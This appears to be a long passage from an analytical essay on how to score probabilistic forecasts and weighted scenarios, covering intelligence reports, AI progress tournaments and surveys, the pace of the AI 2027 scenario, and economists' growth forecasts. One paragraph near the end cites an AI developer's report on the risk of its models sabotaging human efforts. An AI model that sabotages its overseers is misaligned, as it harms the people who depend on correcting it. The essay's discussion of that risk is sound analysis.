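Forecasts of single events differ from weighted scenarios. A forecast of a 10% chance of a coup can be right or wrong regardless of the other forecasts in the report, while the weights of a bull, a base and a bear case must add up to 100%, and each case may combine several events. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", which most resemble the steps in a scenario. The intelligence forecasts also have much shorter time horizons than most strategy documents. The Canadian forecasts mostly looked up to a year ahead, and the average forecast in the rounding study came 76 days before its question closed.

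Some tournament questions came closer to scenarios because they had more than two possible answers. For Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012, volunteers divided 100% probability between two named candidates and a catch-all "neither". Moore and colleagues chose this format because earlier research had found that people overestimate an outcome's probability when they focus on it alone.

Friedman also recommends comparing several possibilities. In 2002 American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. An author who writes three scenarios already has to consider alternatives, although the choice of scenarios can affect the probabilities assigned to them.

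Corrections for overconfidence do not carry over from one group to another. The correction that best fit the Canadian analysts' forecasts implies that events they gave a 75% chance happened about 90% of the time. Statements that the officials gave an 80% chance were true 55% of the time. Without a record of their own forecasts, people writing a strategy document cannot know whether to make their weights bolder or more cautious.

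The US National Intelligence Council has published the *Global Trends* series, the closest thing to a long-range strategy document from an intelligence agency, since 1997. Each edition looks 15 to 20 years ahead. Horowitz and Tetlock examined the series' record in Foreign Policy magazine in 2012. An extract in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) mentions a 1997 forecast that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. It came true, but because it had no probability attached, nobody can tell whether the forecasters were suitably confident.

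One forecast about a leader came true because the government that had commissioned it overthrew him. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) discuss the opposite problem, the paradox of warning, in which policymakers act on a forecast and prevent the event. They saw no sign of this in the ten documents they studied. They suggest measuring the effect by scoring forecasts that clearly influenced events separately from those that clearly did not. Companies could do the same for technology forecasts that affect their own investments.

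The reports omitted some important events altogether. The Washington Times (2012) reports that *Global Trends 2015*, published months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, predicted that terrorists would keep attacking American facilities abroad. It mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of an attack on American soil. A scorer who checks only the events in a report would miss this failure. A catch-all category would at least have shown the probability assigned to developments the report did not describe.

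Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the council to put "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities" on possible futures, as quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012). If each edition gave probabilities for its scenarios, the scenarios could be scored, but the results would come slowly. By the end of 2026, only the editions about 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025 had reached their target years, so even a perfect record would contain only four outcomes.

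## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

AI forecasts can often be checked sooner than those in *Global Trends*, because many concern test scores or revenue only a few years ahead. Forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated how well AI would do on several tests. In 2025, a different group predicted such scores much more accurately, but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

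### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

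| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But a model that is better at mathematics is probably better at other tests too. If one cause produced all four results, the chance of all four could be as high as each group's lowest probability, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results therefore favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if the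 results are independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they share one cause.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters expected less and so were closer. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. People who generally expect technology to change slowly will therefore look like worse forecasters if the questions are only about AI than if they are only about carbon capture.

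Educated members of the public did far worse than the superforecasters or the experts, scoring about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But even the superforecasters and experts, as individuals, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen, which favored both rules. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no better than extending the trend.

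The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with their estimates of the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on the resolved questions is little help in deciding whose long-range risk estimates to trust.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, asked 421 people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It found them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years of it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were not a typical group of experts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

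| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
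| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five forecasts of benchmark scores were almost exact. Epoch AI also calls the forecasts for OSWorld and SWE-Bench Verified fairly close, but they look less accurate when judged by how much scores improved. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median forecaster expected a gain of 16 percentage points, and the actual gain was 9. On OSWorld, the expected gain was about 36 points, and the actual gain was 48. Some people answered before OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores, which had been 55% on SWE-Bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath, so they expected larger gains than these figures suggest.

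Forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench more than any other test score. Some had tried to predict what companies would report as well as what the models could do, and had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because a model that wins cybersecurity competitions might also be useful to criminals.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the error in the revenue forecasts. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the three companies' annualized total was closer to $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the December figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

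The only probabilities in the survey's results concerned OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for models acting autonomously, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. On the Brier scale where 50% always scores 0.25, these forecasts averaged 0.26:

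(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

Three related outcomes are far too few to judge calibration. OpenAI also controlled the ratings, and it dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score the forecast for it.

### Early results for 2026

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, invited forecasts of test scores, revenue and public opinion for the rest of the year. Forecasts of year-end values cannot be scored until the year ends, but some others already look too low.

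The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how long the longest such task would be by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so most of the growth that the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened.

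The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath were also too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the benchmark's three easier tiers. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date.

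### The Millennium Prize forecast

The panel also forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, and only one had been solved when the panel answered in August and September 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

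About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

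The solution is weak evidence of whether 60% was a good probability. It favours a forecaster who said 60% over one who said 50% by odds of only 1.2 to 1. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them below 30% and a quarter above 81%. The solution favours a forecast of 81% over one of 30% by less than 3 to 1.

The date of the solution is more informative. The median probabilities implied that if AI found a solution by 2040, there was a two-thirds chance it would do so in the 2030s. If the chance was spread evenly within each period, the expected date given success by 2040 was around 2033, seven years later than the actual date. The panel gave a 10% chance of success by the end of 2027, which implies less than a 5% chance by early September 2026 if the monthly chance was constant.

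Suppose two forecasters both gave a 60% chance by 2040, but one gave 10% by the end of 2027 and the other gave 30%. The solution in 2026 favours the second by 3 to 1, but their forecasts for 2040 did equally well. The early date is also indirect evidence that 60% was too low. If the chance of success had been 30% a year, a solution in the first year would have been unsurprising, and the chance of a solution by 2040 would have been over 99%.

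The experts' shorter-range forecasts were close to those based on the historical rate alone. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of 0.04 a year. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Experts who gave low probabilities often cited this history, while those who gave high ones tended to ignore it or argue that AI had changed the odds. Historical rates are usually a sensible starting point, but this one was based on a single solution, found before capable AI existed.

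Experts with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". It later emerged that the problem was Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, published the solution, and the predicted date was off by about two months.

The panel's rules count the forecast as correct only if the Clay Mathematics Institute reports a solution by the date in question, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. If it reports no solution until it awards the prize, the 2027 forecast will count as a "No" even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Some experts gave this waiting period as a reason for low probabilities, so their 10% may partly reflect how long the prize committee takes as well as how fast they expect AI to progress.

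Forecasters on Metaculus answered different versions of the question. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) was about who would solve the next problem, not when. In November 2025, forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) required AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this before 2030. That is higher than the panel's 20%, even though the panel's question had an easier condition and a later date, so the choice of forecasters can matter more than the wording.

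### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then surpasses humans at everything during 2027. It contains many dated figures, so its authors can measure how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company's value rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly one-third.

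*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the AI Futures Project published in February 2026, estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI earning about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was well behind. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%.

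The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The authors considered these less important than direct measures of what AI can do, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. Giving every prediction equal weight raises the pace to 75%, or to 84% using the median. The authors explain their reasons for their method, but they chose it after seeing the results.

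It can be hard to say what a scenario predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace on the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Growth was at 104% of the pace on a corrected graph made with the same model.

On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* revised the project's estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for its calculations. The project had dropped some older predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025, where the scenario had been much too optimistic. It had also split its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research into separate figures for public and internal models. The revision therefore does not necessarily mean that AI sped up between February and August.

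The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a priority, but the authors saw no sign of this. They call their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error, although they suspect they chose a poor measure of it. But the scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the actual gap was about seven months.

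Forecasters can use the pace of progress to adjust a scenario's dates. At 75% of the predicted pace, a milestone placed 20 months after publication would arrive after about 27 months, or about 31 months at 65%. This assumes a constant pace, although the scenario's authors expected slower growth in computing power to reduce it and help from AI researchers to increase it.

The pace measures only how far events have departed from a single storyline, so it cannot show whether that storyline was given a suitable probability. A forecaster who gave it a 5% chance and one who gave it a 60% chance would both score 75%. The storyline was also not every co-author's central forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median date of 2030 for AI that could program better than any human, while AI 2027 placed it in 2027. Testing the probabilities would have required a published range for the pace itself, such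 as an 80% chance that it would be between 40% and 120%.

### A hit rate without probabilities

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with up to ten predictions for the following year. The next edition grades them. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

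Few AI commentators keep such a complete public record, but its 48% hit rate cannot show whether the authors were well calibrated, because they did not say how likely they thought each prediction was. The same 33 hits could mean very different things:

| Probability, if the authors had given every prediction the same one | Expected hits out of 69 | What 33 hits would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | Too little confidence |
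| 50% | 34 or 35 | Good calibration |
| 80% | 55 | Far too much confidence |

The forecasters say most of their predictions are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. A hit rate of 48% would show considerable skill if such events typically happen 20% of the time, but none if other people would have expected half of them to happen. Forecasters can also raise their hit rate by choosing safer predictions, without learning anything new about AI.

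The hit rate also cannot measure discrimination, meaning whether the forecasters gave higher probabilities to the predictions that came true. It would be the same even if they had privately given nearly all of the hits a 90% chance and nearly all of the other predictions a 10% chance.

The "partial" grades make the record harder to interpret. Counting all of them as hits would raise the hit rate from 48% to 67%. For the ten predictions made in 2025, it would rise from 20% to 70%, because five were partly right. The authors grade their own predictions, although they publish a reason for each grade so readers can disagree. For example, they predicted that opposition to data centres would affect the 2026 elections, and graded this as partly right because the opposition became a campaign issue but the forecast also included an effect on the results.

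Many of the predictions that missed were right about the direction of events but too early. One prediction from 2018 was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. This didn't happen until about 2022. A forecast with probabilities for several dates could have earned some credit, as the Millennium Prize question allows.

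### Who was wrong, and about what

The tournament and the 2025 survey give only limited evidence that people who follow AI closely forecast it better. The tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead, while the survey covered one year, and the survey's respondents already knew about the developments that had surprised the tournament's participants. Within the survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster gains on tests but were no more accurate than the others.

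*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that events the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. Some of their predictions were therefore further off than the overall pace of *AI 2027*. Company leaders can see unreleased models, but they have money at stake and choose which predictions to make in public. A fair comparison would require asking all the groups the same questions on the same day.

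Accuracy may depend as much on the type of question as on the type of forecaster. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. *AI 2027* also overestimated public concern, but its revenue forecast was close. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar division in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts mostly came true, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Nardo argues that forecasters could extend steady trends in computing power and test scores, but had no similar trends for politics.

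The *State of AI Report* fits this pattern only loosely. Up to its 2024 edition, 7 of its 10 predictions about industry were correct, compared with 2 of 8 about geopolitics and investment. If the report were equally accurate on both topics, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Luck is an even more likely explanation because this comparison picks out the best and worst topics after the results are known.

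Revenue also came in above one forecast and below another. The $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 was almost double the survey's forecast. But a 2026 scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, a different fast-progress storyline, found revenue well below the storyline's figure of roughly $100 billion a year. Even the highest estimate, from March 2026, was about $60 billion. Claims that AI is moving "faster than expected" therefore mean little unless they specify whose expectations.

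### How many independent tests

The tournament, the survey, the panel and *AI 2027* produced dozens of results, but far fewer independent ones. The 2025 survey's five test scores tend to rise together because they come from the same models. If their forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, the five scores would provide less information than two independent results, and a hundred such scores would provide only about as much as two.

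A single model can change several results at once. When OpenAI announced o3, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%, and the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose by almost 17 points. One Anthropic model accounted for the doubling of METR's measure in 2026. The olympiad result, the FrontierMath scores and the Millennium Prize solution all depend on rapid progress in mathematical reasoning. Mathematics is unusually suited to AI because computers can check many of the answers, so these results may be weak evidence about forecasts of AI in medicine or government.

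Forecasters have therefore seen only perhaps two or three separate surprises. That is enough to doubt narrow ranges and very low probabilities for progress in AI, but not enough to justify applying the same correction to every forecast. Raising all the 2025 forecasts in response to the tournament's results would have improved the one for Cybench, but worsened the one for SWE-Bench Verified and the nearly exact ones for RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

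More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he does not, which would be almost no evidence about which group had judged the risk better.

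## Scenario probabilities in AI strategy and risk reports

Some AI reports give probabilities to whole scenarios as well as to single results. For example, when Murphy and colleagues published the first results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, although the experts had answered a different question.

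### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The three scenarios describe what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable at the task as a human professional was in 2025.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of jobs that take a person about 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human does better |
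| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Faster improvements to existing technology | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a major prize |
| Cars | Cannot yet drive themselves everywhere | Drive anywhere on the road that a person can | Also drive off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
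| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Because progress may be uneven, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, plans to ask panelists in December 2030 which scenario is the best match overall. In 2025 it asked them to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario.

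### What the 23% measures

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared the survey question to an election. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, because vote share and probability of victory are different quantities.

Suppose two experts both answer 23% for the rapid scenario. The first thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The second is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid. The first expert gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance of winning the vote, and the second gives it no chance.

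The first expert's best answer is 23%, even though they are certain that the share will be either 0 or 100%. The institute scores such answers by their squared error, and the best answer under that rule is the average of what the expert expects. If it used the absolute error instead, the first expert's best answer would be zero.

The predicted share equals the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". It would equal the probability of rapid progress only if panelists never misjudged whether progress had been rapid.

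Asking for the chance that "rapid" will win the vote would not solve the problem completely. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This person expects the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid, and 20% if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

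0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36.

A 23% belief about AI has become a 36% forecast of the panel's verdict.

Nobody knows how many respondents noticed these differences. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, later said he had misunderstood the question. The report also described the question in two different ways, as a probability of rapid progress in the main text and as a probability about panelists' choices in a footnote. As titotal points out, the question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were supposed to estimate.

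Ezra Karger, a coauthor, defended asking how the panel would vote. He said the institute wanted a question it could score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened. In his view, even an expert who would call any outcome rapid can usefully predict how colleagues will vote. Karger also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other supporting evidence.

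By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it cannot correct the answers of people who misread the question. titotal recommends asking for the probability of each scenario directly and asking about the vote separately. The first answer would show what experts believe, and the institute could score the second.

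### Whether "slow" is slow

Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario is ambitious and that respondents had no "none of these" option. In a comment on titotal's article, Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. The household robots seemed especially unlikely, since Metaculus's median forecast for a reliable one was mid-2032.

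Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that a "best match" question needs no such option, because even stagnation would count as slow. Murphy also said that some respondents had the opposite view to Bouchard's, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Murphy is right about the logic, but that logic makes the 28% harder to use. A government preparing for stagnation would want to know how much of the 28% refers to a world with no further progress, which the answers don't show. The report's summary added to the confusion by describing slow progress as a plateau close to current abilities.

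The choice of scenarios may also have influenced the answers. People who see three descriptions may assume they cover the normal range of expert opinion and treat the middle one as the central forecast. People also tend to shift their estimates toward equal probabilities for whatever categories they see. If this effect were as strong as in the earlier battery example, an expert whose evidence supported a 9% chance for one of three scenarios would report 16%.

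The institute could measure these effects by randomly giving half of the respondents a different set of scenarios in which the slowest is stagnation. Murphy said the institute was testing the effects of wording on the panel, but no result for this question appears to be available.

Events in 2026 have weakened Bouchard's complaint, at least for research. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. AI has already exceeded that scenario in mathematics by solving the Navier–Stokes problem in September and helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, though these results are little evidence of whether robots will be able to load dishwashers by 2030.

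### The panel's answers in 2026

When the panel forecast the scenarios again in February 2026, the median forecasts were 24% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid. These figures are not directly comparable with the original 28% and 23%, which were averages. A few very high forecasts can raise an average without changing the median, so the drop from 23% to 20% doesn't show that experts had become more sceptical.

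Answers to a different question suggest that the panelists expected slightly more from AI than before. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of past technologies. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The institute reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individual answers moved by less than one level.

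Nobody will be able to score these answers, because the institute considers the question of which level AI reached too subjective and does not intend to decide it. Readers can see from a shift of 0.2 levels that opinion has moved, but they won't be able to tell whether it has become more accurate.

The same survey included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was better designed, because it asked for a probability rather than a share of votes and specified what would count. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

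The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it did, expected it in 2050. That implies only a 40% overall chance of AGI before 2050, though readers could easily mistake 2050 for the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance conditional on AGI arriving this century must reach 62.5%. The experts' median forecasts put that conditional chance at 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065, and interpolating between them gives a date of roughly 2057.

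### What economists expect from each scenario

Economists gave the rapid scenario a lower probability than the panel did. The Forecasting Research Institute published its survey of economists in March 2026 as a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) also issued it. The institute used the same three scenarios but asked for probabilities that added up to 100%. It also asked how fast the American economy would grow in each.

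| Scenario for 2030 | Average probability | Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | Median growth forecast, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% a year | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

(The growth figures for the slow and moderate scenarios are from before the institute adjusted the sample to match the experience and location of the economists it had invited.)

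At first sight, an overall forecast of 2.5% is surprising. The economists thought that moderate or rapid progress was more likely than not, but growth had already averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. The weighted average shows that their answers are consistent:

0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5.

The overall forecast is modest because the growth forecasts for the three scenarios are close together. Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most tasks, the median economist expected growth only 1.3 percentage points higher than in the slow scenario. Many economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

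The exact scenario weights hardly affect this forecast. Treating the panel's original figures as probabilities (28% slow, 49% moderate, 23% rapid) raises expected growth in 2025–2029 from 2.5% to only 2.6%. The growth forecasts for each scenario matter more. If progress was rapid, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year in 2045–2049, while economists expected 3.5%. The institute's own analysis also found that economists disagreed about the economy mainly because they disagreed about AI's economic effects, not about how fast AI would improve.

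The probabilities may also depend on who is asked. The economists on the panel gave rapid progress a median probability of 20% in February 2026, twice the median in the economists' survey. The two groups answered at slightly different times, and both were small. Only about 3% of the experts the institute contacted for the economists' survey completed it, and the final sample included 69 economists.

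Each scenario also leaves a wide range of possible growth rates. For 2025–2029, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts in the rapid scenario were 1.2% and 5.5%. Even if rapid AI progress were certain, growth could still be slower than the economists expected under slow progress.

Readers can use such ranges to check a report's consistency before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance and is 90% sure that growth would exceed 6% in that scenario. The overall chance of growth above 6% is then at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, so the forecaster's overall 90th percentile cannot be below 6%. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists gave overall ranges that were too narrow to fit their forecasts for the rapid scenario.

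The growth forecasts will be hard to test. If progress is moderate, nobody will find out whether 3.3% was a good forecast for the rapid scenario. The same applies to the panel's mid-2026 forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which include a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

Forecasts about AI risk are often conditional. METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI matched top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027, including how likely it was that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. If AI does not reach that level by 2027, these forecasts cannot be scored.

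### Reports that use words

Other reports describe scenarios without giving probabilities. The first International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts for an international group of governments, said that AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. It gave no probabilities for the three and explained that experts disagreed.

Disagreement among experts is a good reason not to publish a single probability, but a report could include the spread of their estimates instead. In the economists' survey, a quarter of respondents gave the slow scenario less than 17% and another quarter gave it more than 60%. These figures show how much the respondents disagreed, and the institute can score each person's forecast later.

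A lack of evidence is another reason to use words instead of numbers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, based its scenarios for advanced AI on its staff's assessments and on sources such as the International AI Safety Report and Epoch AI's work on how AI systems scale. Trends and descriptions of risk can help show that a scenario is possible, but estimating the probability of the whole scenario would still require judgement.

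AI developers often describe the risks of their own models in words rather than numbers. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of its models sabotaging human efforts in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. A number such as 0.3% might suggest more precise knowledge than the company has, but readers could take "very low" to mean 1% or 0.1%. The difference in total risk grows as companies release more models. If the risks were independent, 50 releases would have about a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe at 1% each, and about a 5% chance at 0.1% each.

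A developer could avoid false precision by publishing a range, such as 0.01% to 1%, with the reasons for each end. Readers could then see whether the developer had raised or lowered the estimate in its next report, which is hard to tell when it writes "very low" in both.

### Making room for something else

Readers of a weighted report may want to correct its probabilities themselves. Suppose an insurer's report on fraud committed with AI gives a 25% chance to a bull case with losses of $10 million, 50% to a base case with $40 million, and 25% to a bear case with $200 million. The expected loss is

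0.25 × 10 + 0.50 × 40 + 0.25 × 200 = $72.5 million.

The insurer then checks similar reports from the past and finds that 30% of outcomes did not fit any of the futures they described. It adds a catch-all category with a probability of 30% and multiplies the other weights by 0.7, which gives 17.5%, 35% and 17.5%. The three original cases now contribute $50.75 million to the expected loss. The total depends on how much the insurer would lose if none of them happened:

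| Average loss in the catch-all category | New expected loss |
|---|---|
| $20 million | $57 million |
| $72.5 million | $72.5 million |
| $200 million | $111 million |
| $500 million | $201 million |

Adding a catch-all category can lower the expected loss, leave it unchanged or nearly triple it, depending on how bad the unexpected outcomes are assumed to be. The insurer therefore needs to estimate their severity as well as their probability, for example from the losses in those past cases.

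The surprises sometimes show which of the three cases was given too much probability, and multiplying every weight by 0.7 doesn't use that information. In the Norwegian oil forecasts, about six times as many fields produced less than the P10 as produced more than the P90. An insurer with a similar record should put most of the catch-all probability on losses above $200 million and little on losses below $10 million.

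The 30% is uncertain. If it came from nine surprises in 30 independent reports, two standard errors either side would give a range of about 13% to 47%. With an average loss of $500 million in the catch-all category, the expected loss could then range from $128 million to $273 million. Reports that all missed the same event would provide even less information.

Borrowing the 30% figure from another field adds a larger uncertainty. About half of the results in the later study of Norwegian oil fields fell outside the companies' ranges, compared with 86% for the American energy scenarios. Using these rates instead would raise the insurer's expected loss from $201 million to $286 million or $440 million, respectively. Neither rate measures how often a report on AI fraud will omit the actual outcome.

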